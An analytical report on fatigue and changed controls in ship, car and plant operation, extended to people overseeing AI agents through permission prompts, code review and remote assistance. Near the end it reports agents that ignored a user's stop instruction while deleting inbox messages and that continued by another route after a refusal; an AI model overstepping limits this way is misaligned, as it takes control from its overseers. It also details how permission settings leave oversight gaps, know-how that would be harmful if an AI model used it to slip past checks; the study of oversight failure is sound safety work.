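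Sailors can't get the sleep a rule requires if there are too few people to do the work. GAO found that crews fell short of the size the Navy's studies called for by 8% in October 2016 and by 15% in September 2020. Filling that gap is the expensive part of the remedy. Shorter watches also mean more handovers. A post that changes hands every three hours has eight handovers a day, compared with four on a 6/6 schedule. At each one, the next sailor may misunderstand which station has control or which mode the system is in.

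Some cheaper measures are easy to defend even without strong evidence. The Navy's 2022 survey found that workload and uncomfortable mattresses were the two main causes of poor sleep, and the Navy expects to finish developing new mattresses by September 2028. Seapower reports that researchers installed 300 pairs of thick bunk curtains on one destroyer to keep out light. The sailors liked the curtains, and the researchers were using wrist monitors to find out whether they also improved sleep.

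The Navy has been slow to build the wider programme. As of January 2026, GAO reported that the Navy had put one office in charge of fatigue and expected to have a plan for funding and introducing a fatigue system by September 2027, ten years after the McCain collision. Cordle (2026), a retired captain, writes in *Towards a Fatigue Management System for the U.S. Navy* that there was still no Navy-wide programme. He describes the 2025 collision of the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman, for which a risk briefing had identified fatigue among senior leaders, and says they would not have been allowed to fly an aircraft in that condition. His comparison suggests that measuring fatigue helps only if somebody has the authority to relieve a tired person and a replacement is available. Seck (2026), in *These Navy ships have the most sailor burnout, study finds*, reports that exhaustion remains common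 across the fleet.

### Choosing when to change the controls

The remaining operator measures concern timing and are based mostly on judgement. Difference training teaches people how new equipment differs from the old before they use it for real work. Aviation regulators require it when pilots move to a new variant of an aircraft they already fly, and it can range from a handout to simulator sessions, depending on the size of the change. The Navy now does something similar. Sullivan describes instructors showing the Fitzgerald's crew how their existing console differed from the one that would replace it, and the Delbert D. Black's crew practised simulated faults on a replica bridge.

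This should work better than letting sailors find out at sea, but neither account includes any measure of later errors. The Citation pilot pressed the wrong autopilot buttons in training and still passed his test. A more useful test would require people to perform the changed action quickly while busy with another task, then recover from a mistake. For the McCain's sailors, that could have meant transferring one throttle, losing steering, and regaining it.

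People should also be rested when they train, as the small satellite study recommended. But training on unfamiliar controls takes time from crews who already have too little. GAO warned that the Navy had not allowed for the hours sailors would spend on its new training programme, which could add to their fatigue. Managers could reduce this risk by providing cover for those hours.

A second rule is to avoid changing the configuration at a demanding moment. According to Professional Mariner, the NTSB criticised the decision to transfer the McCain's throttles in such a busy waterway. The captain ordered the transfer because the helmsman was struggling to do two jobs, so simply banning transfers in traffic would have left him struggling. It would have been better to split the jobs before entering the traffic, while there was time to notice a mistake. This requires the captain to plan ahead and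 an extra sailor to stand watch for longer. For the UPS crew at Birmingham, the equivalent would have been to abandon the approach when the planned mode failed, which would have used some extra fuel and delayed their arrival.

The third rule is not to use new equipment for the first time on a night shift. No trial supports this directly. The reasoning is that sleep loss does the most harm during the body's night, and operators probably make the most slips in their first shifts on a new panel. Engineers often prefer to install equipment at night or at weekends, when it disrupts production least, and a plant that runs around the clock must eventually use it at night. The plant could finish the work in the morning, let day crews use the panel for a week, and put an extra person beside the operator for the first few nights. The overtime and delay seem worthwhile for a control that can stop a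 pump, but hardly for a display that doesn't affect plant operation.

### Monitoring drivers and detecting alcohol

Cars have no roster or watch officer to keep unfit drivers off the road, so the NTSB's recommendations after the Philadelphia and San Antonio crashes rely on the car to detect them. In letters dated 14 April 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked Ford to change its driver monitoring system so that it adds up short glances away from the road and distinguishes looking at the road from looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, to require the same of all new cars with partial automation.

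Euro NCAP already uses stricter criteria than Ford's five-second timer. To earn its top ratings, a car must alert a driver who looks away for more than 3 seconds, or for a total of 10 seconds within 30, and only a 2-second look at the road resets the count. The San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of his last 30 seconds, so a system built to these criteria should have warned him about his repeated glances. But he might not have kept watching the road afterwards. Ford's system alerted him twice in the last half-minute, and he still spent most of the last 5 seconds looking at his screen.

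Ford and NHTSA's first replies to the NTSB's recommendations were noncommittal. Ford said in a statement quoted in CarPro's *NTSB Cites Driver Inattention in BlueCruise Fatal Crashes* that investigators had found "no quality defects or equipment failures" and that it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration". It also called alcohol a key factor in the crashes, although in San Antonio the drunk driver was in the car that the Ford hit. NHTSA said it was conducting three investigations of BlueCruise and would review the recommendations, according to CBT News' *NTSB faults Ford BlueCruise*. The NTSB had asked for formal replies within 90 days, or by mid-July.

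The NTSB also repeated its 2022 recommendation that every new car be able to detect alcohol without any action by the driver, and prevent or limit driving if it does. Congress ordered such a rule in 2021 with a three-year deadline, which NHTSA missed. CBT News reports that a bill to repeal the requirement is in committee.

NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026) gives the reasons for the delay. The agency knows of no product on sale that detects alcohol impairment both accurately and passively. Even a very accurate one would make many mistakes, because Americans make about 227 billion car trips a year. NHTSA says that 99.9% accuracy could mean "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year. Simple multiplication gives a larger number:

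227 billion × 0.001 = 227 million

NHTSA also cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. If the system were right 99.9% of the time for drunk and sober drivers alike, it would correctly stop about 127 million trips and wrongly stop about 227 million, so almost two out of three stops would be mistakes. That share is probably too high, because a sensor should make most of its errors near the legal limit, and most sober drivers have no alcohol in their breath.

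The cost is modest compared with the harm. The *HALT Fact Sheet* (2026), from the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving, puts the initial cost of a breath-based system at $150 to $200 per car. Fitting it to the roughly 16 million new cars sold in the United States each year would cost $2.4 billion to $3.2 billion annually. NHTSA values the deaths in alcohol-impaired crashes in 2023 at $165 billion, so once most cars had the system, preventing about one in fifty of those deaths would cover the annual cost.

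The stronger objections are false alarms and the question of what the car should do if it detects alcohol while moving. NHTSA warns that stopping in the lane could be dangerous, and the stationary car in San Antonio shows why. Preventing the car from starting is safer. NHTSA says breath-test locks, which require the driver to blow into a device, are effective for people already convicted of drunk driving. An alcohol sensor would not stop a sober driver who has been awake for 22 hours.

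### Is more automation a remedy for fatigue?

The strongest case for automation is for devices that act by themselves in an emergency. Fatigue doesn't affect an automatic brake, and the driver doesn't have to understand it or take over from it. The NTSB cites several studies in which collision warnings and automatic braking reduced crashes. A federal rule that applies to most new cars from September 2029 requires automatic brakes to prevent a collision with a stationary car at up to 62 mph and to activate at up to about 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that if a car travelling at 74 mph began braking 146 feet before the obstacle, it would hit at about 39 mph. According to a study it cites, the lower speed would cut the chance of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%.

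The two Fords had automatic braking, but it did not activate in either crash. They were built before the rule, and the NTSB thought their systems probably could not handle approaching a stationary car at highway speed at night. This kind of automation is therefore a good remedy only in the conditions its makers have tested it for.

Evidence is much weaker for automation that does the routine work and leaves a tired person to watch. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared Nissan and BMW cars that had partial automation with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features, and found that the cars with partial automation did not crash less often. But the study covered all drivers, not just tired ones. Lane-keeping might still prevent a crash when a driver nods off for two seconds, and the Berlin students with the more automated aid coped better at night while it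 was running.

But those students were slower to find faults once the aid was switched off, and drivers in simulators got sleepy sooner when the car drove itself. People may also set out on a drive they would otherwise have postponed. The NTSB thinks drivers should not rely on driver assistance to make up for fatigue, distraction or impairment. That is the sensible default because there is so little evidence on tired drivers specifically, and anyone who sells partial automation as a cure for tiredness should have to show that it works on tired people.

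The same distinction applies in a control room. At Texas City, an automatic cut-off that stopped the flow into the tower at a set level would have helped the tired operator without requiring him to act, though it would have needed a better level sensor than the ones that failed that day. A system that ran the whole start-up and called him when it got stuck would have required him to take over on his thirtieth consecutive shift.

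Every added function also needs rules about when it is on. Shepardson reports for Reuters that Ford drivers could switch off automatic emergency braking and still use BlueCruise. The NTSB has asked Ford to allow hands-free driving in new cars only when the braking is on. A tired driver would then not have to remember whether it is on.

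## Does the same pattern affect people who oversee AI systems?

Like the Ford drivers, people who supervise AI agents have to remember which protections are on. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task in many steps, such as fixing a software bug or clearing an inbox. Depending on its settings, it asks a person for permission before every step, some steps or none. A developer who approves forty requests in an evening relies on modes and habits much as the control-room operator does.

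Researchers have good evidence that approval becomes routine for people who oversee AI systems, and some evidence that this problem gets worse during a session. They have almost no evidence on sleep loss, so the comparison with cockpits and ships' bridges is still mostly an analogy.

### The jobs in late 2026

A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code displays a command for the user to approve. The user can allow it once, refuse it, or write a standing rule that lets similar commands run without approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), developers make dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. Here, long sessions and the number of requests play the role of impairment, in addition to any ordinary tiredness.

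The permission settings are the equivalent of the control panel, and their defaults can change. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans. In this mode an automated check approves or blocks each action, so users who had not chosen a setting stopped seeing most of the usual permission prompts.

Other people review finished work. For example, a coding agent submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a program, and a reviewer approves it, comments on it or asks for changes. Long queues and repetition can tire the reviewer, and the model that writes the code may change while the review page looks the same. Some reviewers check AI decisions about people, such as rankings of job applicants, but the best recent data on how reviewers change over time come from code review.

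Remote assistants help driverless cars in situations the software may not handle correctly. For example, a car might stop at confusing roadworks and propose a path, which the assistant approves or replaces. Some assistants work nights, and their tools and the areas they cover change as their companies grow.

### Approving by habit

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most commands are safe, so this figure doesn't prove carelessness. If one command in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99%. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, which suggests they look harder at some requests than others. However, people also reject harmless plans that aren't what they wanted.

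Many users have removed the permission prompts instead of reading them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting the agent run some shell commands (text instructions to the computer) without asking. Almost all of them had a rule broad enough to let the agent run nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed.

Reading approval prompts does not always help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few involved both). The paper gives the example of a request to run a set-up script. The request looks routine, and because the prompt shows only the command and not what the script will do to the user's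 files, a rested person would learn no more from it than a tired one.

Anthropic's most useful evidence is an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in a coding environment made for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

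| | Automated check blocked the command | Automated check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

A tester and the check working together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone.

The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the drop, but so could differences between the testers. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. The published account gives no information about sleep or time of day.

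Even if tiredness explains the whole decline, that is only 12 percentage points. Five in six testers approved the dangerous command near the start of a session, when they should have been freshest. They may have cared less because the code wasn't theirs. Anthropic also sells the automated check that performed better, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

### What "approval fatigue" means

Developers and security researchers call this pattern approval fatigue, a slightly misleading name because well-rested people can also approve by reflex. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. These causes call for different remedies, since sleep would relieve fatigue but not deadline pressure.

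Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) described adjusting how closely they checked an AI's work to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in it. Under time pressure, they prioritised finishing the task over understanding how the AI had produced the result. One asked an agent to build something, checked a few functions and carried on without reading the code. Some realised only later that they had been checking less. This resembles compensatory control, although it is often sensible to spend less effort on low-stakes work.

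The sleep-deprived Berlin students checked their aid's advice more carefully than the rested ones did, so sleep loss may not make all of this worse. Sleep-deprived people approving an agent's commands may or may not be similarly careful.

If the number of prompts were the main problem, people who saw fewer should judge them better. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested a design meant to reduce that number. 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action individually, and another relied on an automated reviewer. The rest wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing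 private information.

The rules cut the prompts from 18 to an average of 10.9, but people with rules let through 148 of 245 overreaching actions (60%), compared with about 40% in the group that approved everything individually. They had personally approved 133 of the 148. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision, and when the prompt came they said yes. Writing the rules may have made them feel safe already, though the experiment can't show that. Eighteen prompts is also few compared with the hundreds a developer may face, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of volume.

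### Reviewers who comment less

People who review AI-written code also become more approving over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents on the code-sharing site GitHub. The reviews covered about seven months of 2025.

| | Each reviewer's earliest tenth of reviews | Each reviewer's latest tenth |
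|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The median time between an agent submitting code and a person reviewing it rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second. Yu and colleagues think the code waited longer in a queue and then got less attention. They favour habituation as the explanation, meaning that people inspect less after many reviews in which nothing went wrong.

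A simpler explanation is that the code got better. The companies updated all four of the main agents during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality. They found that, on the same projects, approval of human-written code fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of agents' code rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. This makes it unlikely that reviewers had become more lenient about all code, but improving agents would produce the same pattern.

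Yu and colleagues also found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, but the two are hard to separate because they rise together for any one reviewer. The drop in comments is better evidence for habituation, though good code also needs fewer comments. The reviewers certainly gave less visible scrutiny, but nobody knows whether they missed more faults.

A change over seven months also resembles the control-room operator's habit of answering the alarm without reading the label, and is not the kind of fatigue that a night's rest removes.

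### Surveys of "brain fry"

Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026), in *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, surveyed 1,488 US workers at large companies for the Boston Consulting Group. They use "brain fry" to mean mental fatigue from excessive use or constant monitoring of AI tools. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of the workers who used AI reported it, and those who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk. Fortune (2026) reports that people whose AI tools needed a lot of oversight put in 14% more mental effort and had 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Some described a "fog" or "buzzing" that made them walk away from the computer.

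These are workers' own reports, gathered once, so they can't show that overseeing agents caused the fatigue. The most enthusiastic users may already have had the heaviest workloads. Some workers may also be impaired but feel normal, like Van Dongen's volunteers, and a survey would miss them. The survey didn't test how accurately workers caught an agent's errors, which would be a better measure.

### Changes behind the same screen

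Permission settings can create the kind of trap that caught the MD-88 crews. According to Anthropic, auto mode suspends any standing rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, such as a rule allowing every Python command. The rule takes effect again as soon as the user leaves auto mode.

Suppose a developer wrote such a rule in the spring and has forgotten it. In auto mode, the automated check examines each Python command. Late one night, before a delicate change, she switches to manual approval to be more careful. Python commands now run with neither a check nor a prompt, so she has less protection than before.

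This example is hypothetical, but about 48% of active command-line users had a rule of this kind in June 2026. A rested developer could make this mistake by reasonably believing that manual approval means more checking. A tired developer might be slower to wonder why the prompts weren't appearing.

Claude Code can also leave auto mode without the user asking. It goes back to manual approvals after the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The prompts therefore return when something unusual is happening and the user has got used to not seeing them. Bainbridge described the same arrangement in process plants, but an agent does no further damage while it waits for an answer.

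Switching between tools may also cause slips. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that two other coding agents, Copilot CLI and Codex, offer separate choices for approving one action and for granting permission for a session or longer. Someone who answers prompts by reflex could pick the broader permission because it sits where another tool puts "yes". This is a guess, but the error would resemble the Citation pilot's.

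The largest change may be one the user can't see. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made the company's coding agent worse in spring 2026.

| Dates | What changed | What users experienced |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March – 7 April | Anthropic lowered the default setting for how long the model reasons | Less capable answers |
| 26 March – 10 April | A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices |
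| 16 – 20 April | Anthropic added a hidden instruction to keep answers short | Poorer code |

Users complained from early March, but Anthropic could not easily distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback at first, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems. Engineers needed more than a week to find the bug once they started looking. A user at the end of a long session had little chance of telling whether the agent had changed or had just made several mistakes by chance.

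Telling users about the change did not solve the problem either. Anthropic announced the lower reasoning setting in a message inside the program. After complaints, it added start-up notices and a visible control for changing the setting back, but most users stayed on the new default. Some may have preferred the faster answers, and others may have missed the notices, as the McCain's crew missed the small green text.

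Research suggests that updating an AI model can temporarily harm people's oversight of it. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) summarises earlier findings that an update disrupts people's sense of when to rely on a system, and that the joint performance of person and machine drops substantially, then recovers as people adjust. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites evidence that people often keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse.

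People who oversee AI systems may adapt faster when they know the model is new. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) compared the messages of 246 people before and after they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, two older OpenAI models. By their last sessions with GPT-3.5, they had settled into nearly fixed ways of phrasing requests. With GPT-4, their phrasing varied about as much as a beginner's. But these people had chosen the new model. When a company alters a model without changing its name or interface, users don't get that cue to start exploring again. The study also measured how people wrote requests, not whether they caught mistakes.

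### Helping driverless cars at night

Remote assistance is the job most like those in the accident reports, because remote assistants work shifts at consoles and help vehicles on public roads. In early 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven US companies how they run remote assistance. Several, including Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, described their assistants' working hours in their replies.

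| Company | Working hours | Some measures against fatigue |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12-hour day or night shifts, alternating between three and four days a week | Fatigue training, time off for fatigue, protected reporting |
| May Mobility | Daytime shifts of just over eight hours, including lunch | A 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, and a questionnaire before each shift |
| Tesla | About 7.5 hours of active work, for at most five days in a row | Software that detects inattention |
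| Waymo | Staggered shifts, including one from 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. | Assistants can log out whenever they are tired, and requests go to someone else |

Aurora's night shift most resembles the schedules at Texas City, although its workers get several days off each week. May Mobility's assistants report on a questionnaire whether they are well rested, which relies on them judging their own tiredness, though managers also assess them before the shift. Waymo's arrangement is sensible because a tired person can leave without stranding a vehicle, but it also relies on people noticing that they are tired.

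About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, Markey's office criticises this because those assistants have no US driving licence and signals take longer to reach them (250 milliseconds, against 150 for US centres). But the time difference could help with fatigue. 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. in Arizona is noon to 9 p.m. in Manila, so day workers there could cover the American night. Waymo did not say whether it schedules them that way.

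Nobody outside the companies knows how busy the assistants are. Waymo (2026) had about 70 on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. But Waymo says its cars resolve most of their questions before anyone answers, and all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often assistants step in. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether the work is too busy or so quiet that a tired person might doze.

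The job also changes as the cars improve. Around 90% of Motional's remote interactions in 2022 involved getting past unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% in 2026. An assistant who learned the job on those requests now handles a different mix of requests, even if the console hasn't changed. Zoox gives its assistants extra training when it updates their tools or extends the area its cars serve, a form of the difference training pilots get.

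The companies' main safeguard is that the car does the driving and can reject bad advice. Tesla is a partial exception, since its operators can drive a car themselves at up to 10 mph as a last resort. The safeguard does not always work. According to Markey's office, the NTSB found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from an assistant and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. Markey's office asked whether the assistant had a US licence and whether a slow connection had delayed the picture, but it did not raise fatigue. There is no public evidence about the assistant's sleep or display. The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance, so it has no federal limit on shifts specific to this work.

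### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help to select job applicants, assess creditworthiness or control border crossings. Developers must design these systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely.

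Developers must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, but awareness offers modest protection. Several of the Berlin students accepted a false diagnosis despite a warning.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026) by the international law firm Orrick. The amendment appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, says some other high-risk rules will not apply until 2028.

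Article 14 does not mention the overseer's sleep, working hours, alcohol or workload. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A regulator could read "support" to include breaks and relief staff, but the article does not clearly require either.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act addresses interface changes indirectly at best. It requires an interface that suits oversight, and a new screen could meet that requirement while contradicting what the overseer learned on the old one. The Act requires a new assessment of a system after a substantial modification, but Article 14 doesn't require anyone to retrain or warn overseers after an ordinary update.

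Article 14 protects against one person's lapse only in remote biometric identification, such as matching faces to a watchlist. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The McCain's normal steering mode similarly used two people. Most of the jobs in this section fall outside Article 14. Approving a coding agent's commands is not a listed high-risk use, and the EU regulates driverless cars mainly through its vehicle-approval rules.

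### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

When a person oversees an AI agent, the agent proposes the wrong action and the person's whole job is to catch it, whereas an operator at a control panel presses the wrong button and then has to notice their own mistake. Impairment should therefore matter as much as it does at a control panel, but a changed interface should matter mainly when it makes the error harder to see or when the user thinks a check is on and it isn't.

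*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points to another similarity. The user pursues a goal with the agent while also granting permissions, judging its accuracy and anticipating what could go wrong. The McCain's captain could split the work between two sailors, but a person working alone with an agent has nobody to share it with.

The clearest difference is how much time people have to decide. The crew of a destroyer moving at 20 knots can't put off decisions until they are rested, but an agent that has asked for permission will wait until morning. For this kind of oversight, the best remedy for sleepiness is therefore simply to leave risky requests until after a night's sleep. Yu's reviewers took a median of 13.5 hours to respond, so they evidently had time, but they may not have given the requests enough attention.

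This advantage disappears once the agent stops asking. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, then watched it delete messages from her inbox and ignore her instruction to stop. An agent may also continue after a person refuses its request. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit.

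Bridge crews don't face a comparable volume of work. A developer who gets 200 prompts a day and spends 30 seconds on each would need an hour and 40 minutes to read them. Better rest won't make that practical, so some automatic checking seems unavoidable, and by Anthropic's figures it also catches more. But it leaves people with only the hard cases. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, and those users will have had less recent practice at reviewing.

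Researchers have an advantage in studying AI oversight because software can log every uneventful approval with its time and the settings in force, whereas accident investigators rarely know how many tired crews landed safely. Companies can also insert a harmless fake error and see who catches it, which on a ship or an aircraft is safe only in a simulator.

None of the researchers cited here has tested fatigue and a changed AI interface together. To do so, Anthropic's experimenters would need only to randomly assign testers to work rested or after a night awake, and change the layout of the prompts halfway through for half of each group.

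Splitting 1,053 testers four ways would put about 263 in each group. If they refused dangerous commands at the same 13.6% rate, each group would produce around 36 refusals. Chance alone could move the estimated interaction by about 8 percentage points up or down, which is more than half the refusal rate. The researchers would need several times as many testers, or a dangerous command that most people catch when they are rested and know the screen.
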